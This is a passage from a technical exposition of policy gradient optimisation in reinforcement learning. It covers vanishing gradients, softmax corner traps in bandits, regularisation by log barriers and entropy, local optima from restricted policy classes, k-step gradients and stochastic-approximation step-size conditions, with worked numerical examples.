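For H = 600, the gradient is at most 3⁻¹⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷², and the shortfall is at least 75. The true shortfall is about 221, almost the whole value of the best policy. Standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds away any change of less than about 10⁻¹⁷ in a probability near 1/4, so an ordinary gradient step would leave the policy unchanged, even though the gradient is exact.

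### Why second derivatives do not help

Methods for escaping saddle points rely on upward curvature, but in the chain the higher derivatives are also tiny. The same bound of 3^(−H/4) holds for all derivatives up to order H/(40 log(2H)) − 1. With H = 600 the bound covers only the gradient, and from H = 900 onward it also covers the second derivatives.

A derivative of order k measures the joint effect of k small changes to the policy. In the proof, this derivative is a sum of at most 2ᵏk! products. Each product describes the agent's movement along k + 1 stretches of the chain, and each change lets the agent skip at most two states between stretches. The agent must still cover about H − 2k states by chance under the old policy, so every product is exponentially small. When k is small compared with H, there are too few products to offset this, so the derivative is exponentially small too.

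### Coverage and deliberate exploration

Gradient domination still holds in the chain but guarantees almost nothing, because with H = 600 the optimal policy visits the far end about 10²⁸⁴ times as often as the random policy. The mismatch coefficient D is infinite because every run starts in state 0. If runs started equally often in each of the 602 states, D would be only about 221.

The chain is easy for algorithms that explore deliberately. Agarwal and colleagues cite E³ (Kearns and Singh, 2002) and R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2003), which need a number of samples that grows only polynomially with H. R-MAX assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, and plans routes to such actions. In the chain, it tries the actions in state 1, discovers state 2, tries the actions there, and so on. If one trial per action is enough, each state takes about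 seven steps, two for each of the three wrong actions (including the way back) and one for the right action. The whole chain of 600 states then takes about 4,200 steps. The proposition therefore shows a weakness of methods that rely on the gradient, not a difficulty of the decision problem.

### Why nearly deterministic softmax policies look stationary

With softmax scores, the gradient can be tiny even when there is only one state. If a policy takes one action with probability 0.999, the factor π(a|s) makes the entries for all other actions small. The entry for the favoured action is also small, because the policy's average value is almost equal to that action's value, which puts its advantage close to zero. The gradient is therefore close to zero at every nearly deterministic policy, even one that almost always takes the worst action.

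A bandit is a decision problem with a single choice among several actions, called arms. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use a bandit whose three arms pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1. They start with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so the worst arm is the favourite. The average reward is 0.149, which gives these gradient entries:

| Arm | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Gradient entry |
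|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.751 | 0.0376 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0461 |

Arm 1 has the highest advantage, but the score of arm 2 rises more than four times as fast because the policy chooses it five times as often. With a step size of 2/5, the probabilities develop roughly as follows:

| Step | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.940 |
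| 100 | 0.012 | 0.956 | 0.032 |
| 2,000 | 0.004 | 0.995 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.0005 |

Gradient ascent takes more than 7,000 steps to leave this corner of the simplex. After 2,000 steps, the gradient has a length of about 0.0009, but the shortfall is still 0.1. With the starting probabilities of the first two arms swapped, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 steps.

Projected gradient ascent does not have this problem. With the same step size and the original starting point, each step raises arm 1's probability relative to arm 2's by 0.04, and arm 1 has all the probability after 26 steps.

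The worst arm causes much of the delay. When arm 2 has almost all the probability, its advantage is about 0.8π(3) − 0.1π(1), where π(1) and π(3) are the probabilities of the other arms. Any chance of choosing arm 3 lowers the average reward and so raises arm 2's advantage. Arm 2's score rises at a rate about equal to this advantage, while arm 1's rises at only about 0.1π(1), so arm 1 gains on arm 2 only once π(1) is more than four times π(3).

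More actions can make the delay longer. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that softmax gradient ascent can stay at least 0.9 below the optimum for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. Suppose one of 10,000 arms gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and all start equally likely. With a step size of 1, the probability of choosing the rewarding arm takes about 10,000 steps to reach 0.1.

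### Convergence in the limit

Softmax gradient ascent still finds the best policy eventually. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with exact gradients the value converges to the optimum from every state, provided that:

- training starts in every state with positive probability;
- the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8.

The bandit shows why the policy can't stay in a bad corner forever. Arm 1's score always rises because it is the best arm, and arm 3's always falls because it is the worst, so the ratio π(1)/π(3) grows at every step. While arm 2 dominates, π(3) shrinks only about as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. At each step, the logarithm of the ratio grows by an amount proportional to π(3). The sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, so the ratio must eventually pass 4, and arm 1 then starts to gain. The proof for general decision processes is longer and works by contradiction, starting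 from the assumption that some action keeps a positive advantage in the limit.

The first condition can matter. Mei and colleagues give a process in which each state leads only to itself. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient for that state's scores is always zero, so the scores never change.

### The rate and its hidden constant

Mei and colleagues also prove a rate. For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, the proof is short. Let δ be the shortfall. The best arm's gradient entry is its probability times its advantage, and its advantage is exactly δ. If c is the lowest probability that the best arm has during the run, the gradient's length is therefore at least cδ. The objective is 5/2-smooth in the scores, so a step of size 2/5 raises it by at least (cδ)²/5. This means that 1/δ grows by at least c²/5 per step, and after t steps

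δ ≤ 5/(c²t).

If all K arms start equally likely, the best arm's probability never falls, so c is at least 1/K and the bound is at most 5K²/t. With three arms, this bound reaches 0.1 after 450 steps. From the bad start in the example, c is about 0.0037, and the bound takes more than three million steps to reach 0.1. Gradient ascent actually needs far fewer steps, but both the actual number and the bound depend strongly on how small the best arm's probability becomes.

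The 1/t rate cannot be improved for plain softmax ascent. Mei and colleagues show that, for large t, the shortfall in a bandit is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best two arms. As the policy approaches the optimum, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the shortfall, so progress slows.

For decision processes with many states, the shortfall is also at most a constant divided by t. The constant contains 1/c², where c is now the lowest probability that the policy gives the optimal action in any state at any time. The theorem guarantees that c is positive but gives no explicit lower bound for it. Agarwal and colleagues had conjectured that convergence time could grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

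### A process that takes exponentially long

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show that c can be extremely small even under favourable conditions. The gradients are exact, all actions start equally likely, and training starts in every state equally often, so D is at most the number of states |S|. For every γ between 0.96 and 1 and every large enough |S|, they construct a process with at most three actions per state. Reducing the average shortfall to 0.07 takes at least

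(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and η is any step size below (1 − γ)²/5.

The process contains a chain whose length is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). State s has three actions, for which the names here are only labels:

| Action | Immediate reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | slightly more than for gambling | the process ends |
| Gamble | about 0.5 | usually ends, but with a small probability leads towards state s − 2 |
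| Continue | 0 | leads towards state s − 1 |

Continuing in every state is optimal and gives a return of almost 1. But at first the policy performs badly in the earlier states, so continuing is worth less than leaving. The score for continuing in state s therefore falls until the policy in state s − 2 has improved.

Suppose this takes W steps, and leave out constant factors. The score for continuing is then about −½ log W. Once state s − 2 has a high value, gambling becomes slightly better than leaving, so the score for leaving drops too, until it is also about −½ log W. The three scores always add up to zero, which puts the score for gambling at about log W. The probability of continuing is now about

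exp(−½ log W − log W) = W^(−1.5).

As in the bandit, the time an action needs to recover is inversely proportional to its probability, so state s takes about W^1.5 steps. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places further along takes about 32,000, the state four places along takes 5.6 million, and the state six places along takes 13 billion. The chain begins with two large groups of identical states. Each of these states gets only a small share of the visits, so the first wait is already of order |S|/η.

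Few states belong to the chain itself, so Li and colleagues make the average shortfall large by adding many states that lead into the chain and inherit its low values.

The theorem applies only to very large processes, because |S| must be at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶. At γ = 0.97, (1 − γ)⁻⁶ is about 1.4 billion. The result rules out a good general guarantee for softmax gradient ascent, but it does not predict how long the method takes on a typical small problem. Natural policy gradient avoids this slowdown, because its bound on the number of steps does not depend on the number of states.

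### Keeping every action likely enough

One remedy is to penalise small probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues add a log barrier to the objective, which is the average of log π(a|s) over all states and actions, multiplied by a weight λ. It tends to minus infinity as any probability tends to zero. The gradient entry becomes

d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a)/(1 − γ) + (λ/|S|)(1/|A| − π(a|s)).

The second term does not vanish for rare actions. Suppose the norm of the whole gradient is at most λ/(2|S||A|). For an action with a positive advantage, the first term is positive, so the second must be at most λ/(2|S||A|), which requires the action's probability to be at least 1/(2|A|). Such an action therefore can't be rare at a nearly stationary point, and the shortfall there is at most 2λD/(1 − γ).

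The penalty also keeps bad actions in use. In the three-armed bandit, a weight of 0.01 moves the optimum to a policy that chooses the best arm about 96% of the time and falls 0.0065 short. For a shortfall of at most ε, λ has to be small, and the bound on the number of steps is

320|S|²|A|²D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²).

With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, D = 10 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1.28 × 10¹⁵, about a hundred times the corresponding bound for projected ascent. Choosing λ also requires an estimate of D.

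Practitioners more often use the entropy bonus, whose weight τ is called the temperature. Entropy is between 0 and log|A|, so the bonus discourages small probabilities less strongly than the log barrier. Mei and colleagues still prove that softmax gradient ascent with this bonus converges geometrically to the best policy for the combined objective. Cen and Chi (2023) state in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* that this policy's value is at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ) below the true optimum.

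The temperature trades accuracy against speed. In a bandit, the combined objective is highest when each arm's probability is proportional to exp(reward/τ). With step size η, the proof guarantees that the distance from the best scores shrinks by a fraction τη times the smallest probability at each step. For the three arms above and the largest step size allowed, η = 1/τ, this gives:

| τ | Shortfall at the new optimum | Guaranteed reduction per step near it |
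|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.009% |
| 0.02 | 0.0007 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸% |

Mei and colleagues suggest starting with the bonus and then switching it off. At τ = 1, the first stage leads to probabilities of about 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18. The best arm is already the most likely, so plain gradient ascent can then approach the optimal policy without first getting stuck. The bound for the first stage grows like exp(1/τ) and also depends on the difference between the best two arms, which is usually unknown. They also consider lowering τ gradually, but prove only a partial result.

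Neither bonus solves the chain with a distant reward, because the policy there is already random and random actions almost never reach the far end.

### Reducing the influence of bad actions

Another approach leaves the objective alone and changes the update. Ian Osband introduced it in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026). The method multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1:

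w(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−A(a) ℓ(a)/τ)), with ℓ(a) = −log π(a).

Here ℓ(a) is the surprisal, which is large for rare actions, and τ is again a temperature. A rare action with a high advantage keeps most of its contribution, while a rare action with a strongly negative advantage loses almost all of it.

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) applies this to the trap in the bandit. After 2,000 steps of plain ascent, the scores of arms 1 and 2 both rise at a rate of about 0.00037, so arm 1 does not gain on arm 2. With τ = 1, the weights are about 0.64 for arm 1, 0.5 for arm 2 and 0.004 for arm 3. Arm 1's score then rises at 0.00024 and arm 2's falls at 0.00023, because arm 3 has lost most of its influence and no longer gives arm 2 an advantage.

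Their escape theorem covers the limit in which τ tends to zero, where actions with a negative advantage drop out completely. Suppose a suboptimal arm j has probability 1 − ε, with ε small, and the best arm has at least ε/K. Under gradient ascent with infinitely small steps, the best arm catches up with arm j, or the policy leaves the region where these conditions hold, within a time of

(4K/(Δε)) log(π(j)/π(1)),

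where Δ is the difference in reward between the best arm and arm j, and all probabilities are those at the start.

Mei and Osband describe this bound as logarithmic in the starting ratio, but it also contains the factor 1/ε, so starting ten times closer to the corner makes the bound more than ten times as large. For the three arms above with probabilities 0.005, 0.99 and 0.005, the bound is about 63,000 units of time. Near-corner approximations give an actual escape time of roughly 1,100 with the new update and 3,700 with the plain gradient. The new update is faster in this example, but the theorem alone does not show this.

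Mei and Osband also prove that the method converges to the best policy in bandits and in finite decision processes whose states all remain reachable. The rate is again 1/t, so any gain comes before the policy nears the optimum.

In one experiment, three arms had rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, and the starting scores gave the second arm a probability of about 0.98. As Δ fell from 0.5 to 0.01, the plain gradient's escape time grew faster than 1/Δ, while the new method's escape time with τ = 1 grew almost in proportion to 1/Δ.

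In the other experiment, a neural network classified handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Mei and Osband first trained it for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give the same digit for every image. They then trained it on the real task for 10,000 steps, with 100 runs per setting. The plain gradient's final error rose with the length of this initial training, while the new method's stayed about the same.

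The new update is no longer the gradient of the expected reward, and this can lead to a worse policy when states share parameters. Mei and Osband give an example in which a process moves to one of two states with equal probability. A certain action earns 10 in one state and loses 100 in the other, while the alternative earns nothing. One parameter sets the probability p of this action in both states, so the expected reward is −45p and the best choice is p = 0. The plain gradient converges to it. In the limit of zero temperature, the new update is

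5p(1 − p)(1 − 11p).

This pushes p towards 1/11, where the expected reward is about −4.1. The update omits the loss of 100 because that action has a negative advantage, and when p is small, the credit for avoiding the loss is too small to make up for the omission. With τ = 1, the method settles near p = 0.116, where the expected reward is −5.2.

*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) notes that the method has another drawback. It is more sensitive than the ordinary gradient to the scale and baseline of the advantages. For example, multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the weights as dividing the temperature by ten.

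## States the policy cannot tell apart: local optima from a restricted policy class

With millions of states, storing a separate action distribution for each one is impractical, so programs often search a restricted policy class, a set that leaves out some policies. State aggregation, for example, sorts the states into groups and uses one action distribution per group. Sometimes the agent must share a distribution across a group because it can't observe which of the group's states it is in.

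The aggregated policies still form a product of simplices, one per group, so projected gradient ascent still converges to stationary points. But with aggregation, these points can be poor even when training visits every state and the class contains an optimal policy.

### One probability for two states

Bhandari and Russo show this with a process with two states, left and right. In either state, the agent can go left or right. Staying on the left has a cost of 1 per step, staying on the right has no cost, and changing sides has a cost of 2. If γ is above 1/2, going right in both states is optimal, because a single cost of 2 is less than the discounted total of 1 per step forever.

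*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, by Alex DeWeese and Guannan Qu, studies this process with γ = 0.8. Runs start on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4. The policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of going right in either state. Costs are negative rewards, so gradient ascent on the reward is gradient descent on the cost.

At θ = 0, a run from the left costs 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. A run from the right costs 2 for the move and 0.8 × 5 = 4 afterwards, for a total of 6. The average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. At θ = 1, a run from the left costs 2 and a run from the right costs nothing, so the average is 1.2.

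For values of θ in between, the first step costs 1.4 − 0.2θ on average. After that, the agent is always on the right with probability θ, so each later step costs 1 + 2θ − 3θ² on average. The later steps have a total discounted weight of 4, and the whole cost is

C(θ) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ².

The cost rises from 5.4 at θ = 0 to 6.67 at θ = 0.325, then falls to 1.2 at θ = 1. Always going left (θ = 0) is therefore a strict local optimum, and gradient descent with small steps converges to it from any θ below 0.325. Using softmax scores does not help, because the slope with respect to the score is θ(1 − θ) times the slope with respect to θ, so the two have the same sign.

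Starting some runs on the right removed the poor stationary points in the two-room process, but it does not remove them here. If runs start on the left with probability w, the slope at θ = 0 is 6 + 3w, which is positive even when every run starts on the right.

### A separate probability for each state

We can also calculate the slope at θ = 0 from single deviations. An agent that always goes left has a total discounted weight of 4.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right. Going right once from the left costs 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 instead of 5, which is 1.8 more. Going right once from the right costs 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 instead of 6, which is 1.2 less. The slope is therefore

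4.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 8.28 − 0.48 = 7.8.

Let x be the probability of going right from the left state and y the probability of going right from the right state. At x = y = 0, the slope is 8.28 in x and −0.48 in y, so gradient descent leaves x at zero and raises y. Once y passes 3/4, the agent stays on the right long enough to make crossing from the left worthwhile. Then x rises too, and the policy reaches the optimum at x = y = 1. With one shared parameter, the two slopes add up to 7.80, so the harm on the left outweighs the benefit on the right and gradient descent stays at zero.

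The proof of gradient domination also fails here. At the always-left policy, visits times largest advantage, summed over states, is 0.48, all of it from the right state. The mismatch coefficient D is 0.88/0.4 = 2.2, so the bound on the shortfall is 2.2 × 0.48/0.2 = 5.28. The true shortfall is 4.2, which is within the bound, so the proof is correct up to this point.

The last step replaces the sum with the stationarity gap, which requires the class to contain a policy that takes the best action in every state. With a shared θ, no policy in the class goes left on the left side and right on the right side, and the gap is zero while the sum is still 0.48.

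### Gains that need several changes at once

DeWeese and Qu call the policy gradient myopic because it measures the value of changing one action and then following the old policy. As with the absentminded driver, only single deviations affect the slope, because if θ rises from 0 to a small number δ, the probability of going right m times in a run of fixed length is at most of order δᵐ.

A single move right from the left state is a poor test of going right, because the agent incurs a cost of 2 to cross and another 2 to come back. Starting on the left, it needs four moves right in a row to come out ahead, which has probability 10⁻⁸ at δ = 0.01. The benefit of repeated moves right appears only in the cost's −12θ² term, which is negligible next to the 7.8θ term when θ is small.

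The two partners with a common payoff had the same difficulty, since neither gained by switching alone. Here the agent has to coordinate with itself at later times. Using a separate θ for each time step does not remove the local optimum if both states share that θ and there are at least two steps, because raising any one probability while the others are zero still increases the cost.

### Restricted classes without poor stationary points

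The two-state class fails Bhandari and Russo's closure condition, which requires that improving any policy in the class gives another policy in the class. When θ is close to zero, the best action is to go left in the left state and right in the right state, but a policy that uses the same θ in both states cannot express this.

Threshold policies for selling an asset, with a threshold that may depend on market conditions, do meet it. The value of waiting depends on market conditions but not on the offer just received, so the improved policy accepts exactly those offers that exceed this value and is again a threshold policy.

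Bhandari and Russo also show what happens when closure holds only approximately. Suppose that, for every policy in the class, the best one-period improvement within the class is within e of the best improvement by any policy, averaged over the current policy's visits. Every stationary point then has a per-period regret of at most

De/(1 − γ),

provided that the one-period problem itself has no poor stationary points. Per-period regret is the shortfall multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns a discounted total into an average per step.

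In the two-state process, e has to be 0.67 to cover every policy in the class. The bound is then 7.4, although the cost per step never exceeds 2. However, the proof uses the error only at the stationary policy. For the always-left policy, this error is 0.096, which gives a bound of 1.06, close to the true regret of 0.2 × 4.2 = 0.84. But we don't know in advance where the ascent will stop.

A weaker condition drops closure and assumes gradient domination within the class:

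(best value in the class) − V(π) ≤ C × gap(π) + e,

for every policy π in the class and some constants C and e. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, call this variational gradient dominance. They show that a general form of closure implies it, and they give a small process in which it holds with e = 0 while closure fails. In that process, the earlier bounds based on closure allow a shortfall more than ten times as large as any that is possible.

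For convex policy classes that meet the condition, they prove convergence to the best policy in the class, up to the error e. Their method, policy mirror descent, improves the one-period objective at each step, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty counts each state in proportion to its visits, so the bound does not depend on the number of states. With exact values and a small minimum probability for every action, the shortfall after k steps is of order

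C²|A|^(3/2) / ((1 − γ)³ k^(2/3)),

in addition to e. Ten times the precision takes about 32 times as many steps.

The theorem's condition comes close to assuming that the class has good stationary points, so the theorem does not explain which classes have them. Every class satisfies the condition for a large enough e. In the two-state process, e has to be at least 5.47, the shortfall at the stationary point θ = 0.325, so the theorem guarantees little there. The theorem also requires a convex class, which excludes the threshold policies because mixing two of them does not give another threshold policy. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of condition as its key assumption for learning from samples.

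### Groups of similar states

For state aggregation, Russo replaces closure with a measure of how similar the grouped states are. The aggregation error ε is the largest difference between the action values Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a) for two states s and s′ in the same group, over all actions and all policies in the class. If every group has a positive starting probability, every stationary point has a per-period regret of at most 2ε relative to the best policy overall, not just the best in the class.

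At a stationary point, the chosen action in each group is the best on average over the group's visited states. So for any other action, the group has at least one state where the chosen action is at least as good. Each action's value differs by at most ε between that state and any other state in the group, so the chosen action is never more than 2ε worse. A single deviation therefore gains at most 2ε in any state, and the loss over a whole run is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2ε per period.

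The bound contains no mismatch coefficient because the argument covers every state in a group, however rarely the policy visits it. The starting probabilities still affect how quickly gradient ascent reaches a stationary point.

In the two-state process, going right has a cost of 2 from the left state and 0 from the right state, and the next state is the same in both cases, so ε = 2. The regret bound is therefore 4, which is uninformative because no step has a cost above 2. The theorem is useful when grouped states are nearly interchangeable. If their action values never differ by more than 0.01, no stationary point has regret above 0.02 per period. But these values are discounted totals, so ε can be large when grouped states lead to different futures.

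Russo compares this with approximate policy iteration, a method that estimates one action value for each group and action and then switches to the action with the highest estimate. Its per-period regret can be as high as

γε / (4(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is about 25, while the bound for stationary points is 2.

The example behind this result is a row of positions, each with two versions that the policy cannot tell apart. Moving inwards has no penalty, and the best policy always does so. Staying has a penalty that grows the further out the agent is, and is smaller by ε in one version than in the other. Averaging the two versions makes staying look better by ε/2 in the version with the larger penalty. This error is just large enough that the method produces a policy that stays at every second position. The next iteration produces a policy that stays at the other positions instead,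 and the method alternates between these two policies forever.

Russo simulated the example with 200 states. Approximate policy iteration found an optimal policy in its second iteration but then got worse and ended in the cycle. Projected gradient ascent converged to the optimum.

Both methods can represent the same policies, so the difference comes from how they search. Russo proves that one form of policy gradient is identical to approximate policy iteration with two changes. The estimates give more weight to states that the current policy visits often, and each update moves only part of the way to the new policy. The first change alone does not prevent cycling, as Russo shows with another example.

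### Following one choice for several steps

DeWeese and Qu's remedy changes how the agent randomizes. They treat a random policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies. The agent draws one deterministic policy, follows it for k steps, then draws again, repeating this throughout. The k-step policy gradient is the gradient of the expected cost under this procedure, and k = 1 gives the ordinary policy gradient.

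In the two-state process, the agent draws "always right" with probability θ and "always left" otherwise. When θ rises from 0 to δ, the probability of k consecutive moves right is δ instead of δᵏ, so the slope now includes their effect. The extra costs in the table are those of moving right k times and then always left, relative to always moving left.

| k | Extra cost from the left | Extra cost from the right | Slope at θ = 0 | Starts that end at always left |
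|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.20 | 7.80 | θ below 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.84 | −2.16 | 1.13 | θ below 0.106 |
| 3 | 0.07 | −2.93 | −1.05 | none |

At k = 3, the cost is about 5.4 − 1.05θ − 3.15θ², which decreases steadily from θ = 0 to θ = 1. The local optimum also disappears at k = 3 in DeWeese and Qu's simulation. As k grows, the cost approaches the straight line 5.4 − 4.2θ, because the first draw determines a larger share of the run.

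The general guarantee concerns an agent that draws one deterministic policy from a stationary distribution and keeps it for the whole run. If costs lie between −g and g, its expected cost exceeds that of the best deterministic policy in the class by at most

8γᵏg / (1 − γ).

The proof compares the stationary distribution with the best deterministic policy. The slope towards that policy depends on how well the policy does over one block from each state where a block starts. These are mostly the starting states of the run, because the first block has 1 − γᵏ of the total weight. What happens after the block also has a weight of only γᵏ, so the slope nearly equals the true difference in cost between the two, up to a constant factor. The errors add up to 6γᵏg/(1 − γ). Keeping one policy for the whole run, instead of drawing again after every block, adds at most 2γᵏg/(1 − γ).

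The comparison uses the starting states directly, so no mismatch coefficient appears. If the k-step objective is β-smooth, projected gradient descent with step size 1/β comes within β/T of the same guarantee after T steps.

For the two-state process, g is 2, and the bound at k = 3 is 41. The bound first drops below 4.2, the difference between the two policies, at k = 14, so the guarantee requires much longer blocks than this process needs. With γ = 0.99, reducing the bound to 1% of the range of possible values requires blocks of 597 steps.

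The method also needs a different kind of policy class, one that allows every probability distribution over the deterministic policies, including those that correlate the choices in different groups. With ten groups and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, so the direct parameterisation has over a million probabilities. A larger k also increases the computation for each gradient, because the method has to evaluate these policies over longer blocks. In the limit, it evaluates every deterministic policy in full. An aggregated policy is a kind of forgetful agent, so the earlier hardness results make an efficient general method unlikely.

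The guarantee covers only comparisons with deterministic policies, and a restricted class can contain a random policy that does better. In the earlier three-exit driving problem, where leaving at the third exit pays 10 and driving past all three pays 1, the best deterministic policy earns 1. Continuing with probability 20/27 at each exit earns about 1.83 on average.

DeWeese and Qu also tested four other processes, all with γ = 0.9. For each, they started from a poor stationary policy and calculated how large k must be for the average advantage to favour the best policy. The values below are rewards, so higher is better.

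| Process | Source of the poor stationary point | Value there | Best value | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents choose matching numbers | each sees only its own number | 24.2 | 95.8 | 3 |
| Two agents press a pair of buttons | they see each other only at the nearer pair | 41.7 | 152.2 | 7 |
| One agent crosses a costly moat | training never visits the far side | 7.3 | 140.7 | 6 |
| One agent chooses between two paths | training never visits the better path | 34.4 | 142.5 | 4 |

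In the last two processes the agent sees the full state, so the k-step gradient can also help when the problem is coverage. It helps only if a block is long enough to reach the distant reward and collect enough of it.

These values of k can be higher than necessary, because they refer to one best policy. In the moat process, that policy always goes right, which loses reward in blocks that start far to the left. Another policy goes right from the starting state onwards and left everywhere else. With k = 3, a block of this policy from the start gains 2.29, and later blocks change nothing. The poor policy therefore stops being stationary at k = 3, not 6.

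## Learning from sampled trajectories: stochastic approximation

Every result so far assumes exact gradients, and computing them requires knowing the rewards, the transition probabilities and the effect of every possible deviation. A program that only plays the game has to estimate the gradient from the trajectories it observes. Sampled gradients still lead to stationary points if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, but the noise can change which stationary point the policy reaches.

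### Estimating a gradient by playing

In the two-partner game, let P(u) be the probability of a pair of actions u and R(u) its payoff. The objective is the sum of P(u)R(u) over the four pairs. Since the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P,

∇f = Σᵤ R(u) ∇P(u) = E[ R(u) ∇log P(u) ].

The agents can therefore play one round and multiply the payoff by ∇log P(u) to get a random vector whose mean is the gradient. Because log P(u) is a sum of one term per agent, each agent needs only its own action and the common payoff. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

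In the direct parameterisation, an agent that plays an action with probability p estimates that action's slope as R/p and the other action's slope as zero. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, where exact ascent heads for the worse agreement, one round gives the following changes per unit of step size, after projection but before any clipping:

| Outcome | Probability | Payoff | Change in p | Change in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
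| Both choose a | 0.06 | 2 | +5 | +3.33 |
| Both choose b | 0.56 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.714 |
| Different choices | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.68 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Variance | | | 1.72 | 0.91 |

The means match the exact gradient. But the standard deviation of the change in p is 1.31, about 26 times the size of its mean, so the agents would have to average almost 700 rounds to bring the standard deviation of the average down to the size of the mean.

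Subtracting a fixed number, called a baseline, from every payoff doesn't affect the mean change in p, because the probabilities always add up to one. With the average payoff of 0.68 as the baseline, the variance of the change in p falls from 1.72 to 1.12.

The same derivation works for longer runs. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the policy. The gradient of the log-probability therefore contains no transition probabilities, so the agent does not need to know them. *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient* (Yuan, Gower and Lazaric, 2022) also describes a refinement called GPOMDP, which credits each reward only to the actions that came before it. For runs cut off after H steps, this replaces a factor of H in the paper's variance bound with 1/(1 − γ). With H = 100 and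 γ = 0.9, the bound is ten times smaller.

### Noise at the edge of the simplex

The first agent's estimated slope for action a has mean 2q and variance

4q/p − 4q².

At q = 0.3, this is about 5.6 for p = 0.2, about 120 for p = 0.01, and about 12,000 for p = 0.0001. The agent rarely plays a, but when it does and the partner matches, the estimate is very large.

On the edge itself, the estimate is biased. Suppose the first agent always chooses b and the second always chooses a. The payoff is always zero, so the estimated gradient is zero and neither agent changes its policy. With exact gradients, both agents would move away from this corner.

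Proofs for the direct parameterisation therefore often require every action to have probability at least some α > 0. In the game, this keeps the variance below 4/α but slightly changes the problem. With α = 0.01, the two agreements move to (0.01, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.99), where the payoffs are 0.98 and 1.96.

Softmax scores need no floor to keep the estimate bounded. The first agent's estimate for the score of a is R(1 − p) after playing a and −Rp after playing b, so its absolute value never exceeds 2. However, this estimate equals the change in p given by the direct estimate, multiplied by 2p(1 − p), so the noise is just as large relative to the mean. A proof that needs bounded parameters must also show or assume that the scores stay bounded.

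### What the step sizes have to do

Robbins and Monro founded stochastic approximation in 1951 with a method for solving an equation whose left-hand side can only be measured with noise. Let ηₖ be the size of step k and gₖ the gradient estimate at the current point xₖ. The standard conditions for gradient ascent are:

- The sum of all ηₖ is infinite.
- The sum of all ηₖ² is finite.
- Given everything that has happened so far, the mean of gₖ is ∇f(xₖ).
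- The variance of gₖ is at most some constant σ².

The first condition lets the ascent travel as far as necessary. If the step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they sum to only 1, and the ascent may settle far from any stationary point. The second condition limits the accumulated noise, whose total variance is at most σ² times the sum of the squared step sizes. Step sizes of 1/k satisfy both conditions, but step sizes of 1/√k shrink too slowly to satisfy the second.

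The third condition rules out a lasting bias. If every estimate were off by the same vector b, the ascent could stop wherever the true gradient equals −b. The fourth condition ensures that the squared step sizes control the noise.

### Expected progress

One proof follows the shortfall r = f\* − f. Without constraints, and with ηₖ at most 1/L, smoothness gives

E[rₖ₊₁] ≤ rₖ − (ηₖ/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖² + Lηₖ²σ²/2,

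where the expectation is over the noise in step k. The middle term is the expected progress and the last term is the damage from noise. A lemma that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971 covers non-negative quantities that fall on average except for additions with a finite sum. Such a quantity converges with probability one, and the total of its expected decreases is finite. A process of this kind is close to a supermartingale, a random sequence that never rises on average.

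The sum of ηₖ‖∇f(xₖ)‖² is therefore finite. Since the step sizes have an infinite sum, the gradient norm cannot stay above any positive level forever. It also cannot rise from ε to 2ε infinitely often, for any ε > 0. Each such rise requires xₖ to move at least ε/L. Once the noise is negligible, this takes step sizes that sum to at least about 1/(2L), which adds at least about ε²/(2L) to the sum of ηₖ‖∇f(xₖ)‖². Infinitely many rises would make that sum infinite.

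Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that this argument needs no bound on the parameters as long as the objective is bounded above, so it is suitable for softmax scores.

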